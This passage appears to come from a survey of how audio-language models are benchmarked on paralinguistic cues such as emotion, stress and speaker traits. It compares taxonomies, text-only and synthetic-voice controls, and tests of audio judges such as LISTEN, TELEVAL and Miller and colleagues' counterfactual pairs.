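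A taxonomy can also classify a question by its format rather than its content. De Seyssel and Dhekane place written multiple-choice questions about recordings only under understanding. They list this format for Dynamic-SUPERB, so a question there about a speaker's age would count only as understanding, even though their definition of indexical information seems to cover age.

Their scheme has two further axes. One lists what the model must be able to do, such as produce speech or assign probabilities to recordings. The other lists what the evaluation needs, such as labelled data, extra training or human listeners. These axes separate tests that share a name. SUPERB and MMSU both test emotion recognition, but SUPERB trains a classifier on an encoder's internal vectors, which requires access to the encoder, while MMSU prompts a finished model to identify the speaker's emotion. The difference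 matters because, as Koduru and colleagues found, a classifier can often detect a speaking style that the model itself fails to name.

*Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025) groups whole benchmarks under four objectives: auditory awareness and processing; knowledge and reasoning; dialogue; and fairness, safety and trustworthiness. A benchmark can serve several objectives. For example, URO-Bench, a set of spoken dialogue tests, appears in five subcategories across three of them.

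This arrangement helps readers choose a benchmark for a purpose, but it puts tests of the same information in different categories. Noticing a sudden change of emotion counts as awareness, classifying the emotion as processing, combining it with stored knowledge as reasoning, and replying to it suitably as dialogue. The survey comes closest to dividing words from voice within reasoning, where it distinguishes inferences based on spoken content from those based on acoustic features. Accent can be a test condition as well as a subject of questions, since some of the benchmarks present ordinary knowledge questions in different accents to test whether the answers change.

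Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap towards Superhuman Speech Understanding using Large Language Models*, arrange abilities in five levels:

1. Transcribing speech.
2. Perceiving basic features such as pitch, loudness, rhythm and speaking rate.
3. Interpreting more complex information, including emotion, sarcasm, age, identity and surroundings.
4. Applying expert knowledge of sound to specific tasks, such as assessing a cough.
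5. Combining all of these abilities across general and specialised tasks.

They reserve "paralinguistic" mainly for the second level and call the information at the third level "non-semantic". They also give emphasis as an example of non-semantic information, which conflicts with the evidence from StressTest. Moving the emphasis from "say" to "she" changes what the speaker implies, and most listeners understand the difference.

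The numbering suggests that each level builds on the one below, but their results do not support this. Qwen2-Audio answered only about half of the volume and pitch questions correctly, while people scored 100% on volume and 96.25% on pitch. Yet the same model outperformed people at recognising emotion, one level higher. Bu and colleagues conclude that developers have trained models directly on high-level tasks and neglected basic perception. The model may instead use pitch to recognise anger but be unable to describe the pitch when asked, just as people sometimes hear that a friend is upset without being able to say what changed in the voice. In either case, the highest level a model reaches does not reliably predict its performance at lower ones.

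### The same tasks in five schemes

The table shows where ten tasks fall in the schemes that assign clear categories to most of them. A dagger marks a disagreement about the kind of information or ability involved, and a dash means the scheme lists no such task. "Seven aspects" refers to de Seyssel and Dhekane's scheme, "objectives" to the survey's and "levels" to the roadmap's.

| Task | SUPERB (2021) | MMSU | Seven aspects | Objectives | Levels |
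|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the words right † | Content | Semantics | Linguistic | Processing | 1 |
| Classifying the intent of a command | Semantics | Semantics | Linguistic, understanding | – | – |
| Choosing how a story continues † | – | Semantics | Understanding | Linguistic knowledge | – |
| Finding the emphasised word † | – | Phonology | Paralinguistic | Awareness | – |
| Interpreting the emphasis † | – | Phonology | Understanding, paralinguistic | – | – |
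| Detecting sarcasm | – | Paralinguistics | Paralinguistic | – | 3 |
| Recognising emotion | Paralinguistics | Paralinguistics | Paralinguistic | Processing | 3 |
| Recognising a speaker † | Speaker | Paralinguistics | Indexical | Processing | 3 |
| Recognising an accent † | – | Phonology | Indexical | – | – |
| Recognising the surroundings † | – | Semantics | Acoustic fidelity | Awareness | 3 |

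Some of these disagreements are only about names. SUPERB's "speaker" category and de Seyssel and Dhekane's "indexical" category cover much the same information, which MMSU includes under a broader use of "paralinguistics". Readers can match the labels by checking which tasks each category contains.

Taxonomies disagree about whether accent is linguistic or indexical. An accent consists largely of differences in vowels, consonants and rhythm, so it makes sense for Wang and colleagues to treat it as phonology in MMSU. But listeners use those differences to infer where a speaker comes from, which is why de Seyssel and Dhekane treat accent as indexical. Doing well on accents therefore raises a model's linguistic score in MMSU, but would raise its indexical score in de Seyssel and Dhekane's scheme. De Seyssel and Dhekane also group language recognition with accent recognition, whereas Bu and colleagues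 place it with transcription at the first level.

Taxonomies agree least on where to put a speaker's surroundings. In one MMSU task, a model is given a recording of someone speaking while a subway train passes and must choose the likely location. Wang and colleagues class this as semantics, though the task fits none of the linguistic subfields they list. The corresponding test in de Seyssel and Dhekane's catalogue checks whether a background sound is still recognisable after a system has rebuilt the recording. This measures the quality of the rebuilt sound, so a high score would not show that the system has learned what a subway is.

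Sarcasm is one of the few points of agreement. Every scheme in the table that covers it classifies it as paralinguistic, based on the vocal cue, though its main effect is on meaning. A reader might take a low paralinguistic score to mean that a model needs better audio perception, when the model detected the flat delivery but failed to infer what the speaker meant.

None of the five schemes has a separate task for lexical tone, although Mandarin transcription tests it indirectly. SUPERB's original tasks include nothing on stress or intonation, so an encoder could do well in all four of its categories and still represent stress and intonation poorly.

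### Tasks, information or abilities

Many of the disagreements arise because the taxonomies sort different kinds of things. Yang, Chi and colleagues took tasks that speech researchers already used and grouped them by the information each was supposed to require. Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 also sorts tasks, but by subject area. Wang and colleagues sort first by ability, separating perception from reasoning, and then by branch of linguistics. The survey sorts benchmarks by purpose, and the roadmap sorts abilities by presumed difficulty.

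De Seyssel and Dhekane sort tasks by what they measure, but their seven aspects are of more than one kind. "Indexical" names a type of information, "understanding and reasoning" an ability, and "codec reconstruction" something a system does to sound. This is less of a problem than in the other taxonomies, because they allow a task to have several labels. But scores for the seven aspects would overlap, so they should not be added up as if they were parts of a whole.

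Finding the stressed word in an utterance and interpreting the stress use the same information but require different abilities. An evaluator who sorts tasks by information should therefore group the two, while one who sorts by ability should separate them. Both arrangements are reasonable. Grouping the tasks indicates whether stress affects the model's answers at all. If it does not, separating them helps to locate the failure.

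A single category label cannot serve both purposes. It would be more useful to record, for every test item, which cue matters, what the model has to do with it, and whether a transcript would be enough to answer. "I didn't say SHE took it" depends on stress, requires the model to infer an implication, and can't be answered from a transcript. The MMSU question about putting a project on ice depends on the words, requires the model to interpret an idiom, and can be answered from a transcript. Readers could then regroup the results to suit their own questions, and a correct answer about an idiom would no longer raise a model's phonology score.

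## Making a test depend on one kind of information

A label such as "emotion" shows what a test item was meant to measure, but a model may still find the answer elsewhere, in the question, the answer options or the words of the recording. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item that asks for the source of a "moo sound". A model that has learned from text that cows moo can answer it without the recording.

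### One emotion item, flawed and corrected

Suppose a test designer wants to know whether a model can hear emotion and writes this item:

- **Recording:** a woman says cheerfully, "You finished the report! I'm so relieved!"
- **Question:** How does the speaker feel now that her colleague has finally finished the report?
- **Options:** relieved, disgusted, terrified, jealous

The question describes a situation in which most people would be relieved, and the other three options hardly fit it, so a model could choose correctly without any audio. Rewriting the question and the options would not be enough, because the woman names her feeling and a model could get the answer from a transcript.

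The corrected version uses the same four words throughout and changes only the voice. An actor says "You finished the report" four times, sounding pleased, annoyed, sad and surprised. As a check, listeners who don't know which emotion the actor intended identify it correctly in each recording. For every recording, the question is "Which emotion does the speaker's voice express?" and the options are those four emotions.

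A model that ignores the voice now gets the same input four times. If it always gives the same answer, it gets exactly one of the four right, and if it guesses, it gets one right on average. The words don't have to be perfectly neutral. "You finished the report" sounds like good news, so a text model might choose "pleased" every time, but it would still score 25%.

This protection comes from using all four recordings together. An evaluator who used only the pleased recording could not distinguish a model that recognizes the tone from one that always answers "pleased". Even the full set does not show which vocal cue a model used, since the annoyed version may be both louder and faster than the sad one. To isolate one cue, an evaluator needs a counterfactual pair, which is two recordings of the same words that differ only in that cue. Such pairs can also be used to test audio judges.

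Few benchmarks consist of such sets, so evaluators apply controls to existing items. The table shows how three imaginary models would respond to five controls on emotion questions. One model answers from the question alone, one reads the words but ignores the voice, and one uses the voice.

| Control | Question alone | Words, not voice | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the audio | Score stays the same | Falls if the words gave clues | Falls |
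| Add noise | Stays the same | Falls once the words are unclear | Falls once the vocal cue is unclear |
| Have a synthetic voice read the words | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |
| Use neutral words | Close to chance | Close to chance | Above chance |
| Make the words and voice disagree | Close to chance | Follows the words | Follows the voice |

Real models mix these strategies, so their results are harder to interpret.

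### Removing the audio

Foo and colleagues ran eight models with and without audio on three benchmarks, MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, which cover speech, everyday sounds and music. Without audio, the models received only the written question and its options. The researchers left out the recording instead of replacing it with silence, because earlier work had found that silence can change a model's answers.

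They summarise the results as a text-prior rate:

$$R_{\mathrm{TP}} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}$ is accuracy without audio and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}}$ is accuracy with it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 48.7% of the MMAU questions correctly without the recordings and 74.8% with them, so its rate is 48.7 / 74.8 = 65.1%. The overall rates for the three benchmarks lie between 60% and 72%.

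These figures make the benchmarks look worse than they are. Guessing gives 25% on MMAU, and the text-prior rate counts those lucky answers as accuracy that survives without audio. Subtracting the chance level $c$ from both scores gives a fairer figure:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}} - c}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - c} = \frac{48.7 - 25}{74.8 - 25} = \frac{23.7}{49.8} = 47.6\%$$

So Qwen2.5-Omni keeps a little under half of its advantage over guessing when it loses the audio.

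For a model that guesses when it has no audio, the published rate has an expected minimum of $c/\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}}$, where $c$ is the chance level. If chance is 25%, the minimum is 25% for a model with a perfect score with audio, but 50% for a model that gets half of the questions right with audio. A weak model therefore looks more dependent on text than a strong one, even if neither gets any information from the text. The rate can fall below this minimum only if the model refuses to answer or the text misleads it.

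The table shows the correction applied to some of Foo and colleagues' results. All figures are percentages, and the chance level is 25% except for MMAU-Pro, where it is 25.9%.

| | With audio | Without audio | Text-prior rate | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMAU:* Audio-Flamingo-3 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 81.2 | 71.8 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 55.9 | 39.6 | 70.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.8 | 48.7 | 65.1 | 47.6 |
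| DeSTA-2.5 | 65.2 | 28.1 | 43.1 | 7.7 |
| *All eight models:* MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 65.1 | 45.0 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 72.1 | 41.9 |

Without audio, DeSTA-2.5 barely did better than guessing, though it appears to keep 43% of its accuracy. Voxtral and Qwen2.5-Omni differ by almost six points on the published rate but by less than one after the correction for chance. MMAU-Pro has the highest published rate, largely because models given audio do worse on it than on the other benchmarks, but MMAU has the highest corrected rate. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy with and without audio, and the chance level, along with any ratio.

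A similar problem arises in *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio that reports scores with and without the recordings. Without them, Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 60.5% to 38.1% and Audio Flamingo 3 from 24.1% to 21.0%. The paper calls the drop substantial in every case, but Audio Flamingo 3's drop of 3.1 points is small. Gemini kept 63% of its score and Audio Flamingo 3 kept 87%. Audio Flamingo 3 did poorly under both conditions, so its higher percentage does not mean that it could infer more answers from the questions alone.

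A high text-prior rate shows that an item is poor evidence of hearing, but it does not show that a model ignored the recordings when it had them. A model with excellent hearing would recognise the cow, and it would also answer the moo question without audio. An item with a low rate may still require nothing from the voice. For example, "What did the addressee finish?" is hard to answer without the recording but easy to answer from a transcript.

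A test designer who checks only a text model could miss clues that an audio model has learned to use. Foo and colleagues gave the written questions, without the recordings, to audio models and to their original text backbones. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Audio-Flamingo-3 have the same backbone, which scored 45.5% on MMAU. After audio training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7%, but Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 60.9%. Audio-Flamingo-3 had evidently learned something that helps it answer MMAU questions without the recordings, perhaps which answers are common for questions of that kind. It had no such advantage on MMAR, where it scored 33.1% and the backbone scored 35.3%.

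Only about a third of MMAU's questions concern speech. The models averaged 67.2% on those questions with audio and 39.5% without it. Audio helped much less on the sound questions in MMAU-Pro, where it raised accuracy only from 41.6% to 44.5%. A result for a whole benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to its speech questions.

Foo and colleagues also tested how much of a recording models need by cutting each recording into two to five equal pieces. Among items that a model answered correctly only with audio, just 3.0–4.2% required the whole recording. But they counted an item as solvable from a piece if the model answered correctly with any of the pieces. With five pieces and four answer options, a model guessing independently at random each time would be right at least once 76% of the time. A model's guesses about the same question are probably not independent, so luck may play a smaller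 part, but the result still overstates how often a short piece is enough.

### Why a small drop under noise proves little

To check whether models use the audio in MMSU, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the recordings, first at half the amplitude of the original sound and then at equal amplitude. All the models they tested lost only a little accuracy, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were using the audio and not just text or statistical patterns.

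A small drop in accuracy under noise can mean that a model makes good use of noisy audio or that it barely uses the audio at all. Suppose a model scores 60% on clear recordings and 58% on noisy ones. If it scores 28% without audio, it must be getting a lot from the noisy recordings, but if it scores 57%, it was getting little even from the clear ones. MMSU's main results include baselines for random guessing (25.37%) and for always choosing the most frequent option (28.06%), but neither measures how well a model does from the questions alone.

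A large drop would be better evidence that models use the recordings, but it would not show whether they use the words or the vocal cues. Noise can hide both, so a model that only transcribes would also do worse. Reporting the word error rate at each noise level would help. If the transcripts stayed accurate while emotion scores fell, the loss would more likely come from masked vocal cues. Even then, noise mainly tests robustness, because a model that understands sarcasm in a quiet recording can still miss it in a noisy one.

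### Keeping the words and replacing the voice

*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) keeps the words of a recording but removes the original voice. Whisper transcribes the recording, and a speech synthesiser reads the transcript once in a female voice and once in a male voice. A sarcastic "You finished the report" becomes two ordinary readings. If a model answers questions about the speaker's attitude equally well from the original and the synthesised versions, the original delivery did not improve its answers.

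They call the difference the recording gain and measure it in two ways:

$$S = O - T \qquad\qquad H = AO - A$$

$O$ is accuracy with the original recording, and $T$ is the average accuracy with the two synthetic readings. $A$ is accuracy with the written transcript, and $AO$ is accuracy with the transcript and the original recording together.

Each measure has a weakness that the other lacks. A synthetic voice has an age, a sex and a tone, so a model that detects these may describe the synthetic speaker and be wrong. Such errors make $S$ larger than the true benefit of the recording. With $H$, the transcript may lead the model to use the voice less. Peng and colleagues therefore rely on patterns that appear in both measures.

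They tested 19 open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks from six benchmarks, including MMAU and MMSU. They sorted most of the tasks into three groups by what an answer requires. In the first group, the words are usually enough. The second concerns the recording as a whole, such as the speaker, the emotion or the scene. The third concerns patterns within the recording, such as stress and intonation. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gains $S$ and $H$ in percentage points.

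| | Open models (average) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Words usually enough:* accuracy | 76.9 | 83.4 | 90.2 |
| *Speaker, emotion, scene:* accuracy | 46.7 | 56.7 | 75.3 |
| Gain $S$ | 9.8 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| Gain $H$ | 8.0 | 14.9 | 23.8 |
| *Stress, intonation:* accuracy | 33.5 | 34.0 | 75.4 |
| Gain $S$ | 3.1 | 1.8 | 26.4 |
| Gain $H$ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 22.6 |

On questions about stress and intonation, the open models gained almost nothing from the original recordings, but Gemini gained more than 20 points by either measure. On questions usually answerable from the words, the average of the two gains was close to zero for both Gemini and the open models, as expected if the control works.

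Gemini's score on the speaker, emotion and scene questions minus $S$ is 47.6%, its accuracy with the wrong voice. Some of this is luck, but questions labelled paralinguistic can evidently be answered in part without the original voice. The gain is also not specific to the voice, because the synthetic readings remove background sounds too. A model that identifies a kitchen from the sound of a boiling kettle has a recording gain even if it ignores the speaker's tone.

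Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about acoustic cues, using recordings from outside the six benchmarks. The model's accuracy on stress and intonation rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, and $S$ rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points. Accuracy on questions answerable from the words changed by only 0.3 points. So most of the improvement came from better use of the recordings, which the accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

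### Neutral words, conflicting words and no words

Another approach is to choose recordings whose words cannot give the right answer. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to build the LISTEN benchmark from existing collections of emotional speech. The benchmark has 7,939 questions in four conditions, and the average clip lasts 3.5 seconds.

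- **Neutral words (3,428 questions).** Actors say sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" with different emotions.
- **Matching words (3,155).** The words and the voice express the same emotion, as when a frustrated speaker says "What the hell is this?"
- **Conflicting words (381).** These are sarcastic clips from television, such as praise for a party in an angry voice.
- **No words (975).** The speaker laughs, sighs or makes another wordless sound.

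In the first three conditions, models answer from a transcript, the recording or both. Chen, Guo and colleagues tested six models but gave recordings to only five, because the sixth, Qwen3-Instruct, takes just text.

They compare each score with three baselines. A uniform guess chooses every emotion equally often. A majority guess always chooses the most common correct answer. The third baseline estimates the accuracy a model would get from its answer habits alone:

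$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of clips for which the model gives answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the fraction for which $i$ is correct. Suppose a model answers "neutral" for 60% of clips and "angry" for the rest, while 20% of the clips are neutral and 10% are angry. If its answers are unrelated to the recordings, its expected accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 16\%$.

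The table shows accuracy from audio alone, in percent, with the answer-habit baseline in brackets.

| | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 12.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Majority guess | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 (12.8) | 37.6 (16.9) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (10.7) | 30.7 (12.3) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
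| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 (10.9) | 36.6 (14.1) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 (11.3) | 42.4 (15.8) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 36.0 (15.6) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |

The neutral-word condition gives the clearest evidence, because the words give no clue to the right emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9%, compared with the 12.8% expected from its answer habits, so it must have used the voice to some extent. It recognised 40% of angry clips but only 8% of surprised ones, which it more often called happy.

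The answer-habit baseline also shows that a high score can mean little. When models received only the transcripts of the neutral sentences, the correct answer was always "neutral", so a model's score was just how often it gave that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, exactly what its answer habits predict. A model that answered "neutral" to every question in the benchmark would score 100% on this part.

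When the words in a clip match the voice, a model could get the correct answer from either one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about as well from transcripts of these clips (38.8%) as from the recordings (37.6%).

With conflicting words, no model given only the audio beat the majority guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.6% when it also had the transcript, compared with 39.0% for the majority guess. But with at most 381 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

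No model beat the majority guess on wordless sounds either. The best score was 22.7%, compared with 32.6% for the majority guess. All five models still scored above their answer-habit baselines, so their answers were somewhat related to the sounds. To match the majority guess, a model would need to know which emotion is most common in the set, which these models did not.

At least one wordless item also has a badly worded question. The item contains only laughter, but the question is about "the literal meaning of this statement". The answer key lists "excitement", so a model that answered "happiness" was marked wrong. Low scores in this condition may therefore be partly due to the questions and labels.

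### Do the models only transcribe?

Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe instead of listening, and some of the evidence supports this. When Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received the transcript of a neutral sentence along with the recording, its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, and the share of angry clips it called neutral rose from 48% to 76%. The recording contained the same vocal cues in both cases, so the transcript seems to have made the model rely on them less.

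Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 34.9% to 41.7% when it received the transcript as well as the audio. A model that only transcribed would gain nothing from the transcript of a neutral sentence, and would not have reached 34.9% from audio alone. "They transcribe" describes Baichuan-Omni-1.5 better, since it scored 16.5% from audio, slightly below the score for always guessing the most common answer.

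The frequent answer "neutral" is weaker evidence of reliance on words than it seems. In the neutral-word condition, Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute it to the influence of the words. Models also tended to call wordless sounds neutral, and the researchers attribute this to the absence of words. A simpler explanation for both results is that models may answer "neutral" when they cannot identify the emotion.

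Chen, Guo and colleagues also did not test people on the LISTEN questions. Some of the choices are hard, such as telling frustration from anger in a few seconds of a stranger's speech. Gemini's 34.9% on the neutral-word questions would show a severe weakness if people scored 90%, but it would look much better if they scored 50%. The baselines show that some models used the voice, but not how much of the available information they missed.

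The newer results from Peng and colleagues suggest that how much a model uses the recording depends on both the model and the cue. Most open models do little more than transcribe the speech when a question is about stress or intonation, but they make some use of the recording when it is about emotion or speaker traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro benefits substantially from the recording on both kinds of question.

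A model's internal states can also contain information that its answers don't reflect, as Koduru and colleagues found for speaking styles. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's internal states. It could tell which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch 88.0% of the time, while the model itself was right only 54.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. "They transcribe" may therefore describe how a model answers, but the model takes in more than the words.

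### When the words suggest the wrong answer

When the words in a test item are neutral, an evaluator cannot tell whether a model that answers wrongly relied on the words or misheard the voice. If the words instead suggest a particular wrong answer, the evaluator can count how often the model chooses it. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) used speech synthesis to create 2,000 such items covering ten paralinguistic tasks. Such an item might have an elderly voice say "I'm still at primary school" and ask for the speaker's age. The models they tested often misjudged the voice and strongly tended to choose the answer that the words implied.

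A conflict test shows which cue a model follows when cues disagree, but not that the model failed to perceive the other cue. Words and voice usually agree in everyday speech, so a model may have learned to give the words more weight even if it can use both. Pang and colleagues' recordings are also synthetic, and some models might do better with natural voices, which can contain more cues than a synthesiser reproduces.

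Newer commercial systems show the same preference. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, who tested four voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. All four acted on the words, for example by approving wire transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices. The systems may have missed the fear or detected it without acting on it, and we cannot determine which from the conflict between words and voice alone.

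FMSU-Bench includes wrong answer options that fit a speaker's words but not the voice, which Li, Zhao and colleagues call semantic traps. In their example, a speaker says "I am so happy today" in a sorrowful voice, and the trap is "joyful and full of passion". Other wrong options describe a voice that sounds close to the correct one, such as "sad with a hint of disappointment" when the answer is "sad with a hint of repentance".

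The two kinds of wrong option can help diagnose errors. If a model misjudges the voice but recognises that it is sad, it should choose an option close to the correct one. If it relies on the words, it should choose the trap. But FMSU-Bench scores the multiple-choice questions by accuracy alone, so both mistakes lower the score equally. Reporting how often each model chooses the trap would show how often words mislead it.

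Traps can also introduce a new clue. If the option that fits the words is always wrong, a model can learn to reject it without hearing the voice. With four options, this raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. Mixing in items where the words suggest the right answer would remove this advantage. A trap also needs a clip in which the words and the voice disagree. When a happy speaker says "I am so happy today", the option that fits the words is correct.

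### Taking away the text clues

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, a benchmark of spoken conversation in Chinese, argue that tests give models a "textual crutch" when they provide instructions or answer options in writing, or use recordings whose words reveal the speaker's emotion or age. In their own test of age, the questions could plausibly come from either a child or an elderly person. In one example, a child's voice says that they have forgotten their key and can't get into the house. A good reply tells the child to call their parents and not wander off, which would be odd advice for an elderly person.

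To test emotion, the benchmark uses two sets of recordings. In one, the words partly reveal the emotion, and in the other a model has to infer it from the voice. GPT-4o graded the text of each reply, and the grades were converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Words give a clue | Voice only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 59.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 53.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 43.5 | 18.9 |

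All 12 models that Li, Chen and colleagues tested scored lower when the words gave no clue. The scale makes the gaps look larger because it squares the grades, turning 3 out of 5 into 36 out of 100. On the original scale, Qwen3-Omni's scores correspond to roughly 3.7 out of 5 with the clue and 2.5 without it. The two sets also use different sentences. One sentence in the voice-only set praises somebody's thoughtfulness in an angry voice, so its words are misleading rather than neutral. Part of the gap may come from this conflict between words and voice, as well as from the loss of a helpful clue.

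Removing the written options from a test prevents models from using them to find the answer, but it also removes the known chance level. An unsympathetic reply could mean that the model failed to detect the speaker's emotion, or that it detected the emotion but responded badly. A multiple-choice question about the same recording would help to distinguish these cases, as long as neither the spoken words nor the options reveal the answer.

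## Recognising a vocal cue and responding to it

Evaluators can tell whether a model missed a vocal cue or responded badly to it by testing four abilities separately. Suppose an angry user says to an assistant, "You finished the report."

- **Naming the cue.** Asked how the user sounds, the model answers "angry".
- **Knowing what reply the cue calls for.** Told in writing that the user is angry, the model prefers an apologetic reply to a cheerful one.
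- **Giving that reply unprompted.** With only the recording to go on, the model apologises.
- **Producing a requested manner.** Asked to read a sentence apologetically, the model does so in a voice that sounds apologetic.

LISTEN tests only the first of these, and TELEVAL grades only the third.

### One sentence, two emotions, two replies

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, designed a test that separates the first three abilities. They were interested in audio judges, speech-language models that grade other models' spoken answers, so the model being tested chooses between two replies instead of composing one.

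Each item is built on a counterfactual pair and written as a tuple $(C, A^0, A^1, R^0, R^1)$, where $C$ is the shared wording, $A^0$ and $A^1$ are two recordings of it that express different emotions, and $R^0$ and $R^1$ are the replies that suit them. For the running example, a user could say "You finished the report" angrily or in surprise. The reply "I should have checked with you first. Shall I reopen it?" suits the angry recording, and "It went faster than I expected too. Would you like to see it?" suits the surprised one. Neither reply names an emotion, and only the voice shows which one fits.

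The judge is tested in two formats. In the single-recording format, it is given one recording and both replies and picks the better reply, as it would when grading a real assistant. In the matching format, it is given both recordings and pairs each with a reply. Guessing scores 50% in both formats. The test has 189 sentences with two recordings each, 378 in total, and the prompts range from no hint to an instruction to attend only to the tone of voice.

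Miller and colleagues added two simpler questions, which they call probes. In the perception probe, $P$, the judge hears the recording and names which of the two emotions it expresses. In the reply probe, $O$, the judge reads the transcript and the correct emotion, without audio, and picks a reply. The final judgment in the single-recording format is $J$. The table gives accuracy in percent with the strongest prompt. In the "two steps" column, the judge reads the transcript with the emotion it named itself and then picks a written reply.

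| Judge | Names the emotion ($P$) | Told the emotion ($O$) | Single recording ($J$) | Two steps | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 86.0 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 92.6 | 53.8 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 57.4 | 84.7 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

Gemini-3-Pro scores 91.0% as a judge when it matches replies to two recordings of the same words, but only 65.3% when it judges a single recording. Matching is easier partly because the judge only has to work out which recording sounds angrier. It also can't give a reply it favours to both recordings. The lower score matters more for grading real conversations, where there is no second recording of the same words to compare. That score drops to 55.2% when the judge gets no hint about tone.

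### The eight outcomes

Each of $P$, $O$ and $J$ is either right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Here they are for the angry recording of "You finished the report", where the apologetic reply is correct.

| $P$ | $O$ | $J$ | What the judge did | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Named the anger, chose the apology when told of it, chose the apology from the recording | Reliable judgment |
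| Right | Right | Wrong | Passed both probes, but chose the cheerful reply from the recording | Failure to combine the abilities |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Named the anger, but chose the cheerful reply even when told of it | Cannot choose a suitable reply |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Took the anger for surprise and replied to surprise | Cannot hear the emotion |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Failed throughout | Complete failure |
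| Wrong | Right | Right | Named surprise, yet chose the apology | Shortcut around hearing |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Chose the apology from the recording but not when told of the anger | Shortcut around choosing |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Chose the apology after failing both probes | Accidental success |

The second row is the most surprising. Miller and colleagues call it a Potemkin failure because the judge seems competent when someone tests its abilities one at a time. Gemini-3-Pro got the final judgment wrong in 26% of the cases where it passed both probes. Those failures make up 19% of all its judgments, so it passed both probes about 73% of the time, and passed both and judged correctly about 54% of the time. The remaining 11 points of its 65.3% accuracy come from recordings on which it failed at least one probe.

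A simple calculation shows how much is lost in combining the abilities. Suppose a judge first named the emotion and then chose the reply that suits it. With two options each time, it would be right if both steps were right or if two mistakes cancelled out. For Gemini-3-Pro, if mistakes in the two steps are independent, that gives

$$P\,O + (1-P)(1-O) = 0.765 \times 0.966 + 0.235 \times 0.034 \approx 74.7\%$$

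The two-step version scored 74.3%, almost exactly this figure. Asking for the emotion first therefore looks like an easy improvement for the Gemini models, although some of the gain may come from reading the replies instead of hearing them. It does little for GPT-4o, whose main weakness is naming the emotion.

Guessing can produce any of the eight outcomes. A judge that guessed every time would get each outcome one time in eight, and would fail half of its final judgments even after passing both probes. DeSTA2.5-Audio failed 51% of its final judgments after passing both probes, so its choice of reply seems unrelated to the emotion it can name. A fixed habit, such as taking every user to be angry, can also look like skill unless the judge must be right about both recordings to pass a pair.

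Miller and colleagues also made 500 pairs of longer conversations in which the words stay the same but the user becomes upset at different points. In one pair, the user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. Later the user asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms and gets a vague answer. The assistant should apologise for the restaurant if the user's voice turns tense after the failed search, and for the bathrooms if it turns tense only at the end.

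No judge got more than 54.5% of these right from a single conversation, even when prompted to look for the change. Hearing was not the main obstacle for the best models. Gemini-3-Pro named the emotion correctly in 88.9% of the user's turns, but even when given all the correct emotions in writing, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time. It had trouble working out what had upset the user.

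### Human listeners and human speech

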